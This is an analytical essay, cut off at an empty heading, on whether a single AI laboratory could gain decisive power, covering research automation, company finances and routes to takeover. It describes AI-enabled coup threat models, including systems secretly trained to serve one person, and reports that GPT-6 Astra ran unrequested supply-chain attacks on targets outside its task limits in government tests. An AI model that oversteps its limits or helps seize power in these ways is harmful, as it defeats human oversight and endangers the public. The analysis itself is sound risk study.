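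Medical science is a poor stand-in for AI research, however. AI researchers' experiments are computer programs, and their main equipment is a data centre that an AI can operate by typing. An AI would therefore face few physical obstacles, though it would still need to manage long projects and use good judgement. Erdil and Barnett can reply, probably correctly, that an AI with those abilities could replace almost anyone who works at a computer. But even if both kinds of automation became possible at the same time, a laboratory could put such a system to work within days, while an insurance company might take years.

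Critics of the essay have suggested several reasons why AI research might be automated earlier than most other computer jobs. One is that researchers are highly paid. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI worker costs $300,000 a year to run. A company would save money by replacing a researcher who earns $1 million with it, but not an accountant who earns $80,000. This reason may not hold for long. If running costs fell by two-thirds each year, in line with the common estimate for software efficiency, the AI would be cheaper than the accountant in little more than a year.

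Research also tolerates failure more than most work does. A laboratory can try 100 ideas, discard 95 and still benefit from the other five, whereas a surgeon's failures harm patients. An AI that only occasionally had brilliant ideas would therefore be useful in research long before anyone trusted it in a hospital. Like the AI Futures Project, the critics also mention light regulation and expert staff. They add that the companies can train AI on detailed records of their own research, such as the full history of their code.

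The critics also reply that economic value differs from strategic importance. Processing insurance claims more cheaply might add more to national output than a better cyberweapon would, but it would do little to decide a conflict between great powers. A government that fears its rivals may therefore use AI first for research on AI itself, chips, hacking and weapons, even if other uses would earn more. Erdil and Barnett's 20% is a share of productivity growth, so it has little bearing on that choice.

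A company can make a similar choice. Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. The company also warned investors that its growing use of AI in research might make its models improve faster than its safety work, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). This is good evidence of Anthropic's intentions, but doesn't show how many chips the company will divert from paying customers.

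### How long would businesses have?

Even if AI research is automated early, businesses could have plenty of time to adopt AI, provided the last stretch before full automation is long. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought paper on a software explosion, estimated the length of that stretch in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, measuring from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them.

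Davidson weights the tasks by their economic value in 2020. He counts a task as cognitive if a person could do it remotely or does it with the brain, so diagnosing a leak counts as cognitive work for a plumber, but turning the wrench does not. "Readily" means that firms would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for human labour, so even at the starting point, where AI could take over a fifth of the work, it would be worth about $10 trillion a year if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

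He measures the gap between the two systems in *effective compute*, the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for the quality of the software. If a better algorithm gets the same result from half as many calculations, effective compute doubles on the same chips. The gap is the effective compute needed to train AI that can do every cognitive task, divided by the amount needed to train AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess is 10,000, but he considers anything between about 10 and 100,000,000 plausible.

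The evidence for this guess is thin, as Davidson admits. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and he guesses that crossing the gap might take two improvements of that size, or a factor of 90,000. Human brains suggest a much smaller gap. People with brains 10% bigger tend to score about 5 IQ points higher, so a very speculative extrapolation gives about 120 extra points for a brain ten times bigger. A model ten times bigger takes roughly 100 times as much compute to train. But AI's abilities are much more uneven than people's, so it may master some jobs long before others, which would make the gap larger than the comparison with brains implies.

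Davidson first works out how fast companies would cross the gap without help from AI. In his simple model, the effective compute of the largest training run roughly triples each year. The table below applies that pace to gaps of different sizes and adds an invented assumption that businesses take five years to adopt the weaker AI widely.

| Gap in effective compute | Years to cross it | When AI that can do every cognitive task arrives |
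|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 | 3 years before wide use of the weaker AI |
| 100 times | 4 | 1 year before |
| 10,000 times | 8 | 3 years after |
| 100 million times | 16 | 11 years after |

If the gap is small, the laboratory has AI that can do everything before most firms have finished installing AI that can do a fifth of it. Adoption within five years would also be quick by historical standards. The first commercial power station opened in 1882. Electricity didn't overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the American economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon*. If AI took that long to spread, even the largest gap in the table would be too small for most firms to install the less capable AI first.

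The constant pace is a simplification. In Davidson's full model, AI speeds up research and companies can quickly devote a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. The median crossing time in his simulations is about three years. His own estimate, which allows for factors outside the model, has the same median, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

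The simulations assume that businesses use new AI as soon as it exists, which Davidson acknowledges is unrealistic. Allowing for delays in adoption, he expects the time between AI *actually* adding $10 trillion a year and AI that could kill everyone to be many years shorter than the model predicts, and plausibly negative, meaning that the dangerous system comes first. He doesn't expect long delays in using AI for AI research or chip production, since neither requires reassuring the public.

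Erdil and Barnett describe AI automating jobs over several years or even decades, which in Davidson's terms means a large gap. Much of their disagreement is therefore about the size of the gap, which nobody has measured. Davidson's model also treats software and compute as the only inputs and doesn't count data separately. If AI needs experience from real workplaces, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, extra compute might not close the gap at all, and businesses would have more time to adopt AI than his median estimate implies.

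### Who pays for the chips?

A laboratory also needs money. AI companies rent most of their chips and pay for them with money from customers and investors. Those investors often include the cloud companies that own many of the data centres.

Anthropic disclosed its finances in its October 2026 prospectus, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq the following month. OpenAI's finances are harder to establish because it has postponed its listing until 2027. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives figures from OpenAI's 2025 accounts. The writer Ed Zitron reported these figures and the *Financial Times* verified them, but OpenAI has not filed them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

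| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $20.9 billion | Press reports of audited accounts |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.7 billion | Public filing |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion | Public filing |

OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar it earned in 2025, and close to half of its spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. The table doesn't show that Anthropic is the better business, because the figures cover different periods and the whole market grew quickly in between. Anthropic's revenue rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026).

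Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months, most of it due to accounting rules rather than spending. Investors had given the company loans that they could later exchange for shares, and as the shares became more valuable, Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and still held about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

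Computing power is the largest expense. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew faster, so the cost fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

The cloud companies invest in Anthropic, supply it and sell its models. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. Google and Microsoft have similar arrangements. Customers who bought Claude through the three companies' cloud services provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Critics call such deals circular, because Anthropic spends money with the same companies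 that invest in it. The deals help laboratories because profits from online shopping, advertising and office software can pay for AI chips before AI has earned the money.

Inference Magazine's "extremely rough" guess is that a laboratory uses about 60% of its compute to serve customers, 30% to train its next model and 10% for experiments. Profit from serving customers has to pay for the other 40%, unless investors do. A laboratory that gave all its chips to automated researchers would therefore lose its income from customers.

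### How much adoption does that take?

A fairly small number of customers can supply a lot of that income. Five customers that Anthropic didn't name provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* (Muppidi and Hirsch). That is about $8.3 billion, or an average of about $1.7 billion each. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that about 250 customers spend at least $10 million a year.

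Use is also fairly broad among large firms. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, including more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. But many of these companies spend more than $100,000 on a single engineer, so a firm can spend that much on AI without having changed much. Erdil and Barnett predicted that laboratories would earn more from ordinary work than from research. Anthropic's sales fit that prediction, since much of their growth comes from businesses that use Claude for office tasks and writing software. Writing software is also the skill that AI research needs most, so the commercial product and the internal research tool are much the same here.

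At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would earn about $68 billion a year, less than a tenth of one per cent of world output. That income and its investors' money have been enough to keep the company at the frontier of AI, with far less adoption than a transformed economy would involve.

But computing costs are growing quickly. Anthropic's rose by a factor of about 3.8 between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, to an annual rate of about $18 billion. If the same growth continued, they would reach about $69 billion a year after one year, $264 billion after two and $1 trillion after three. The last figure is about 1% of world output, and it is hard to see who would pay it unless AI were earning large sums across the economy. Growth at that rate may well not continue, but the calculation shows that the amount of adoption a laboratory needs depends on the size of Davidson's gap.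 If the gap is small, the laboratory might cross it in a year or two on money it can already raise. If the gap is large, the laboratory would have to sell AI so widely that people outside it would notice.

Investors can shorten the wait by paying for sales that haven't happened yet. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share offering and another $26 billion from Alphabet, Microsoft and four chip companies, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Counting all the shares it might have to issue, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, or about 22 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. The buyers must have expected sales to keep growing enormously. Even if they were badly wrong, Anthropic would still have the $107 billion.

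### What if customers lose interest?

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it has raised. The Tech Portal puts its commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Many of its customers can leave at any time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that its margins would come under great pressure if demand slowed.

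Anthropic could last about three years with no revenue, which is close to Davidson's median time for crossing the gap. The Tech Portal reports that the company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it had about $239 billion after the share sales. The three-year estimate assumes that it pays the $69.8 billion due in the first year and spreads its remaining commitments evenly over ten years, at about $83 billion a year. Staff pay would shorten that time, but cancelling some contracts could lengthen it. Anthropic can end one with SpaceX, for example, at 90 days' notice from 2027. A company with OpenAI's 2025 accounts would be in a weaker position, since it would need new money to cover its existing losses.

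A fall in demand could even help research at first. Inference Magazine guesses that training and experiments get 40% of a laboratory's compute. If customers' use fell by half and the company kept all its chips, it could give research 70%, an increase of three quarters. It would be paying for this out of savings, and its managers might prefer to rent out the spare chips. But weak adoption would limit the chips a laboratory could buy in later years more than the ones it already had.

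Investors' patience has had only a mild test. In October 2026, as technology shares fell worldwide, some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Reuters, which didn't name them. When trading began in November, the shares closed 17% above the offer price, even though American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Funding therefore survived a bad market, but Anthropic's revenue had just grown by 47% in three months, so the episode is weak evidence of what investors would do if customers stopped buying.

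### Could a state pay instead?

A rich state could afford a laboratory's current bills. The $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes over the next year is roughly 0.2% of US GDP. A $1 trillion bill would be about 3%, roughly what the United States spends on its armed forces. Governments have spent such sums when they felt threatened, though this usually caused public argument.

More spending doesn't immediately produce more chips, however. Davidson estimated how fast spending on AI could rise once governments and companies recognised its importance, based partly on wartime growth in munitions production and on American defence and space research after the Second World War. Because factories take time to build, he guessed that world spending on AI chips would double about every three years. That is far slower than the recent growth in Anthropic's computing costs. A government that wanted more chips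 sooner would have to take them from other users, and most of those chips would exist only because companies had expected to sell AI to businesses.

A government that funded a laboratory would also expect to use its AI and help decide how it was used. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over the terms of military use, as Moran notes, while it still had many other customers. A laboratory that depended on the state for its chips would find it much harder to refuse the government's demands.

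## Can a few users turn better AI into decisive power?

Suppose a laboratory has the chips, data and money it needs, and its AI is far better than anyone else's. The laboratory doesn't yet have power over anybody. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. The AI Futures Project thinks this obscures the matter, because a large enough gap in intelligence would be obvious, just as a jumbo jet is obviously bigger than a person however one defines size. That may be so, but nobody could tell from the size of the gap how long the laboratory would take to turn its lead into power, or whose help it would need.

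### How much power would be decisive?

The usual definition of decisive power comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has a *decisive strategic advantage* if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for it to achieve complete world domination. It must be able to overcome everyone else, including states with nuclear weapons, so winning an election or a war isn't enough.

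Bostrom distinguished having such an advantage from using it. A government might hold back because of scruples, fear of failure or disagreement among its officials. He thought an AI system with its own goals would be less likely to hesitate for these reasons.

A group could settle who controls the future with less than this. If it took over one very powerful country, it would command that country's army, tax revenue and data centres without having to defeat the army. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, perhaps even a single person, do this.

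The argument starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and either group can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, their refusal would no longer matter.

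Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which this could go wrong:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains its systems to serve him while they appear to serve their users. If armies and ministries adopt these systems, he can later use them against the state.
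- **Exclusive access.** A few people at a company or in a government have far better AI than anyone else, and use it to plan a takeover, hack their opponents or design weapons.

An army that still relies on human crews is hard to take over through either kind of loyalty, however good the AI in a laboratory is. Slow adoption by the state therefore protects people against both. It protects them much less against exclusive access, which is the danger closest to the claim that AI used only inside laboratories could transform the world. The whole argument is reasoning about future systems, so it describes how a coup might work but isn't evidence that one is likely.

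### Who has to adopt what?

The main proposed routes from better AI to power vary widely in how many people must use the AI or go along with its user. The table assumes that the laboratory's AI is excellent at the relevant task.

| Route | Who must use the AI | Who else must cooperate | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | The attackers | Nobody | A way into the victims' networks |
| Persuading the public | A campaign or the AI's supplier | Millions of people who read it or reply | Access to popular websites or apps |
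| Advising leaders | The leaders themselves | The people who carry out their orders | Trust |
| Military technology | An armed force | Commanders, soldiers and suppliers | Factories, materials and training |
| Weapons developed in-house | The laboratory | Contractors, unless it has its own robots | Workshops, materials and tests |
| New products | The laboratory | Customers and suppliers | Factories and sales |

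Selling new products is the slowest of these routes to power. It makes a laboratory rich only as fast as people buy the products, and a rich company still has to obey the law. The economy would also be changing visibly by the time the laboratory became rich.

### Hacking

Hacking comes closest to needing no adoption, because its victims need only depend on computers that an attacker can reach. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI identified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Under the 2025 version of that framework, a model reached this level if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

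That is the company's own rating, but the UK government's AI Security Institute also tested a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to The Next Web's article *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), in some simulated runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or services they already trust. Nobody had asked the model for this attack, and the targets were outside the limits of its task.

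These results are good evidence that AI can complete a complicated attack. They are weaker evidence of how often such an attack would succeed on a real network whose defenders were watching for it, and they don't show how much power a successful attacker would gain.

Past attacks suggest that causing damage is much easier than gaining control. In June 2017, destructive software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence, and American officials put the damage at about $10 billion. It was one of the most costly cyberattacks in history, but Ukraine's government kept functioning and didn't change its foreign policy.

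The precedent is not conclusive, because an AI system could attack thousands of targets at once and keep returning. An attacker might also use hacking to steal money or a rival's AI, or to blackmail officials, rather than to cause damage. But to dominate a nuclear power by hacking alone, the attacker would have to disable nearly all its weapons at once, because a single missile submarine that escaped could still destroy many cities. Hacking therefore seems more likely to support another route to power than to be decisive alone.

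### Persuasion

The AI Futures Project quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay as predicting that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting political events, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that people are already close to the limit of what is possible at these tasks, because much of the remaining error is due to chance.

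The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level. It argues that human talent has a long tail, so someone who had only ever seen one village could hardly have imagined Ronald Reagan or Steve Jobs.

The best test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

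The human persuaders had strong incentives. The debaters included four world champions, had about eight hours of paid preparation, helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000. The table gives the average change in people's ratings, compared with the change after a chat unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Change they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
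| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could easily have been chance. No individual did better than the AI average. The results give more support to the AI Futures Project's view that AI can beat expert humans than to its picture of a long tail of human talent, because people within each group differed little in their estimated persuasiveness.

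AI's advantage came largely from speed. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones.

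A faster writer has less of an advantage outside a live chat. A human team with a week to write a memo to a minister can include as many facts as it likes. The experiments also prevented the humans from pasting in prepared text, so they didn't test the tool-equipped teams that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

Agreeing with a policy isn't usually against one's self-interest either. The fourth experiment comes closer to testing the prediction, because it asked people to give up money. Participants received a £1 bonus, talked with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then donate any part of the bonus to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

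Even this is a weak test of the prediction, because losing part of a £1 bonus hardly hurts anyone, and a person who cares about poor children may be glad to have given. Persuading an official to hand over a password, or a general to ignore the constitution, is a different kind of task. The results are strong evidence against a broader claim, that trained people are already about as persuasive as anything could be in a text conversation. The donations are also some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction, but it remains largely untested.

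The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered about the policies, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

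An invented example shows roughly how much persuasion it would take to swing an election. Suppose 30 million people vote, the margin is one percentage point, and 2 in every 100 people who talk to the AI switch sides and stay there. Reversing the result takes 150,000 switches, or 7.5 million conversations. At 14 minutes each, they would take 1.75 million hours, which an AI with enough chips could easily supply. It would be harder to find 7.5 million people willing to discuss politics with it for that long, and the other side would have to do nothing similar. Repeated conversations might have larger effects, but nobody has tested that here.

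A company that already supplied a popular chatbot would have those people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if all campaigns had equal access to the most persuasive AI, its suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions it would argue for. This is a serious possibility, but it depends on very wide use, so mass persuasion is a poor example of a laboratory gaining power while hardly anyone outside has adopted its AI.

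Advising a few leaders would need much less adoption, and it is the main way Agent-5 gains control in *AI 2027*. A minister who relies on an adviser for months may come to trust it more, but can also check its advice against events and other people. The experiments give little help in deciding which matters more, because strangers in paid online studies are in a very different position from the minister.

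### How fast do armies and governments adopt AI?

A laboratory can gain power from military technology only if an army will use it. The AI Futures Project gives two signs that governments are adopting AI quickly. In a survey of American government employees, 51% said they used AI daily or several times a week. In mid-2025, the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The *AI 2027* scenario had placed such contracts in late 2026, more than a year later.

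Both figures are weak evidence about military power. The survey includes civil servants who draft emails with a chatbot, and $800 million is less than 0.1 per cent of annual US military spending. A contract shows that an army wants to try a technology, but commanders must still decide which jobs to give it, train people to use it and find out how it fails.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption will be slow partly because of regulation, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices and the EU AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk uses. These examples are poor evidence of how quickly armies will adopt AI, because the Food and Drug Administration doesn't regulate weapons and the AI Act exempts military systems. But armies have their own reasons for caution, since an unreliable weapon can kill the soldiers who use it.

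War can overcome much of that caution. Ukraine's army needed drones desperately, and by its government's count the country made more than two million in 2024, after making very few before the Russian invasion of 2022. But Russia adopted drones too, and both sides kept developing defences against them, so neither gained a decisive advantage.

An army may also have to change its organisation before a new weapon makes much difference. Britain was the first country to use tanks, in 1916, and Germany had hardly any during the First World War. But in 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks, although France had at least as many tanks, some of them better armoured. The Germans had put radios in their tanks, grouped them in large formations and trained the crews to work closely with aircraft. These changes had taken years of exercises and argument.

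AI might shorten this process by running simulated exercises and planning the reorganisation. It would help most with work similar to what staff officers already do on computers, such as analysing intelligence or planning supplies. A general could adopt an AI planner in a week, and that might matter in a close contest between similar armies. But overcoming all opposition would probably take large numbers of new weapons.

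### Factories, materials and tests

Suppose instead that the laboratory bypasses the army and develops its own weapons. It can design them on its computers, but to build them it would need metals, explosives, machine tools, a test site, and people or robots to do the work. Nearly all of these come from other companies, some require government licences, and a private missile test is hard to hide.

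Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new weapon normally takes two years to design, one year to test and three years to manufacture in quantity. If AI made the design work 50 times faster, that stage would shrink to about two weeks and the whole project would take a little over four years instead of six. Speeding up design further would hardly help. To finish in about two years, the laboratory would also have to halve the time for testing and manufacturing.

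Some of that is plausible. Better simulations could reduce the number of tests, and AI could fill in the paperwork and organise suppliers. Peacetime weapons projects also waste a lot of time. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first American unit was ready to use it in 2015. Much of that delay came from changed requirements, software faults and budget disputes rather than from physical manufacturing. A determined state with good AI could surely be quicker.

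The AI Futures Project accepts that factories are a harder case for AI but doesn't think the barriers are insurmountable, so the disagreement is about how long the physical work would take. Even an extremely intelligent designer has to wait for concrete to set and for a furnace to arrive. The designer might choose weapons that existing factories can make, or persuade factory owners to convert their plants, but the project would then involve thousands of people outside the laboratory.

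A few kinds of weapon need far less industry. The most worrying are biological weapons, which could kill huge numbers of people without a large factory. They are less useful for gaining control, since a pathogen may spread to the attacker's own side. A group could threaten to release one, but the threat would work only if its opponents believed it and preferred obeying to retaliating.

### Did past inventors gain power?

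The history of technology gives some reason to doubt that a lead in invention brings lasting power. Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that scholars have paid too much attention to which country first develops the most exciting new industries. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which have uses across the whole economy. In his account, the country that gains most from such a technology is the one that spreads it through many industries, which takes large numbers of ordinary engineers, not just a few brilliant inventors.

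He tests the theory on three industrial revolutions.

- **Britain, from the late eighteenth century.** The usual story stresses cotton mills and the steam engine. Ding gives more weight to the spread of machinery through many trades, which Britain managed with its unusually large supply of skilled mechanics.
- **The United States, from the late nineteenth century.** Germany led in chemicals and much of science, but the United States became the leading economy. American firms used machine tools and standard parts in one industry after another, and American colleges trained many engineers.
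- **Japan, in the late twentieth century.** Japanese companies overtook American ones in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected Japan to become the leading economic power. It never did, and Ding's explanation is that computing spread more widely in the United States.

Historians credit steel, electricity, chemicals and cars with making America the leading economy, but American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the relevant innovations in those industries, according to a figure from the book that Chang Che cites in the *New Yorker*.

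Electricity shows why the spread took so long. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that factory owners at first gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, gave workers more independence and changed how they hired and trained them. No inventor could have worked out these changes in advance for every industry.

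Ding's theory is the best historical argument against the idea that a laboratory could win by inventing something first. It suggests that a country with slightly worse AI and much better adoption would end up stronger than the laboratory's own country. But the theory covers only shifts in economic power between countries over several decades, and Ding bases it on just three cases. None of the technologies in those cases could do the work of the engineers who spread them. If AI could redesign factories and train their managers, a shortage of skilled people would no longer hold the leader back, although the physical work would remain.

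A country can also lose its independence long before productivity growth makes it strong enough to defend itself. A government could expect, based on his theory, to overtake its rival in 2050 and still lose a war to it in 2035.

### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear weapons changed world politics within a few years, though no household or ordinary business ever adopted one. The states that had them could threaten each other with destruction, whether or not their economies became more productive. This is a counterexample to the view that a technology must spread widely before it can cause a major shift in power.

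The atomic bomb is a much worse precedent for a change that stays inside a laboratory. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built it, cost about $2 billion at the time and employed around 125,000 people at its peak. The laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, accounted for only a small part of this. Most of the money went on huge plants in Tennessee and Washington State to produce the enriched uranium and plutonium that the bombs needed.

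The bomb also did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, even during its four-year monopoly from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. The United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948. The Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe and tightened its control over the eastern half of the continent during those years. American leaders were also unwilling to start another war, so the limits on their power were partly political.

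Unlike the Manhattan Project, which had to build uranium plants, an AI laboratory can use data centres that companies have already built for commercial reasons. Once it has trained a model, it can run many copies on the same chips. But the Manhattan Project's product was itself a weapon. Unless the laboratory uses its AI for hacking or persuasion, it still has to turn the AI's designs into physical objects, which may require its own industrial project.

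The nuclear case is therefore evidence that major shifts in power do not need wide *civilian* adoption, but also that a few scientists may need a great deal of help from a state. A government that took control of a leading laboratory could supply the factories, soldiers and money that the laboratory lacked. This is the most credible way for a few users to gain power through physical technology, and how fast the government itself adopted AI would then matter a great deal.

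### One attacker and many defenders

Slow adoption matters a great deal to defence, even if forecasters who hold the pace-first view, and who sometimes treat it as irrelevant, are right about everything else. An attacker may need only one good AI system and a small team, while the defenders include hospitals, banks, water companies and local councils, each of which has to act before it is safe.

Suppose that 1,000 organisations run the same faulty program, and that each has a 99% chance of repairing it in time. On average, ten of them remain open to attack. If their chances are independent, the probability that all 1,000 are safe is only about 0.004%. An attacker who needs to get into just one of them will almost certainly succeed, but one who needs to disable most of them will almost certainly fail. Spying or theft may take only one success, while domination would usually take a great many,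 unless everything else depends on a few organisations.

A few decisions can sometimes improve defences for many people. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals use fake messages to steal passwords. They think the best protection comes from email filters, browsers and operating systems that catch suspicious activity, together with staff training. A handful of companies can improve the filters and browsers for hundreds of millions of people at once. Training staff and repairing old or unusual equipment still happen one organisation at a time.

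The AI Futures Project accepts that such measures work against ordinary criminals but doubts that they would work against a vastly more capable AI. It compares the criminals to a spammer, whom a good password will probably stop, and the AI to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which can find a way around the password if it really wants someone's data. The comparison is fair for a single important target. It is less convincing for a whole society, because even Mossad can't give every company its full attention, though an AI with enough copies of itself might.

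Defenders also need access to good AI before the attack. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers Astra's full abilities. Such limits are a sensible way to keep a model from criminals, but they also keep it from most of the organisations that criminals attack. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks. Giving defenders wide access to good AI would be one way to build resilience. It would help most where defenders can act quickly, but if they take years to act, giving everyone the tools at once would help attackers first.

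Societies often improve their defences only after something has gone wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, partly because of automated trading. Regulators responded with new curbs, such as automatic pauses in trading. They could do so because the damage was limited and they still had the authority to act. A laboratory's AI might cause smaller failures before it could do anything decisive, and institutions that learned from them quickly would be much harder to overcome. If the system stayed inside the laboratory until it was extremely capable, outsiders would have fewer failures to learn from.

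## How long could one laboratory stay ahead?

A laboratory with far better AI than anyone else still needs time to use it. If three rivals have equally good AI a few weeks later, all four can hack, advise ministers or design weapons, and none of them can easily overcome the others. If the public can download it by then, it is no longer used only inside laboratories. For AI to transform the world from inside a laboratory, that laboratory's lead must therefore last at least as long as it takes to turn better AI into power.

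### Kokotajlo's argument about leads

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world, even if he accepted Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people who expect a gradual takeoff think it rules out a decisive strategic advantage, because progress will be spread over many projects. Somebody will then always be only slightly behind the leader, they argue, and the followers can unite against the leader.

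He starts with a guess that, on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have beaten the entire world of 30 years earlier. He thinks the Germany of 1939 would have had an advantage of roughly 400 Elo points over every country of 1910 combined. In chess, a player with that advantage wins about 90% of the time. If technology moves 10 times faster, he reasons, a three-year lead should be worth as much as a 30-year lead used to be, and if it moves 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be worth as much.

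Kokotajlo argues that an AI project might gain the equivalent of a 30-year lead in the Industrial Revolution, although no country had one at the time. Britain passed laws to keep its inventions at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out. He thinks a company can keep secrets better than a whole economy can, and would have to keep them for only a few years. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He also expected a leading project to manage without profits for about five years, since DeepMind's parent company was then covering losses of something like a billion dollars a year.

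The leader can stay ahead even if the other laboratories together make more discoveries. In a made-up example, the leader makes 10 discoveries a month and keeps them secret, while the others together make 80 and publish them. The leader can use all 90, so after a year it has 120 discoveries that the others lack.

The followers might respond by sharing their research with one another and withholding it from the leader. Kokotajlo replies that such a coalition would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be a project that could gain a decisive advantage. That is a large concession, because a coalition of dozens of governments is very different from a few people in a laboratory.

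### The mistake he found

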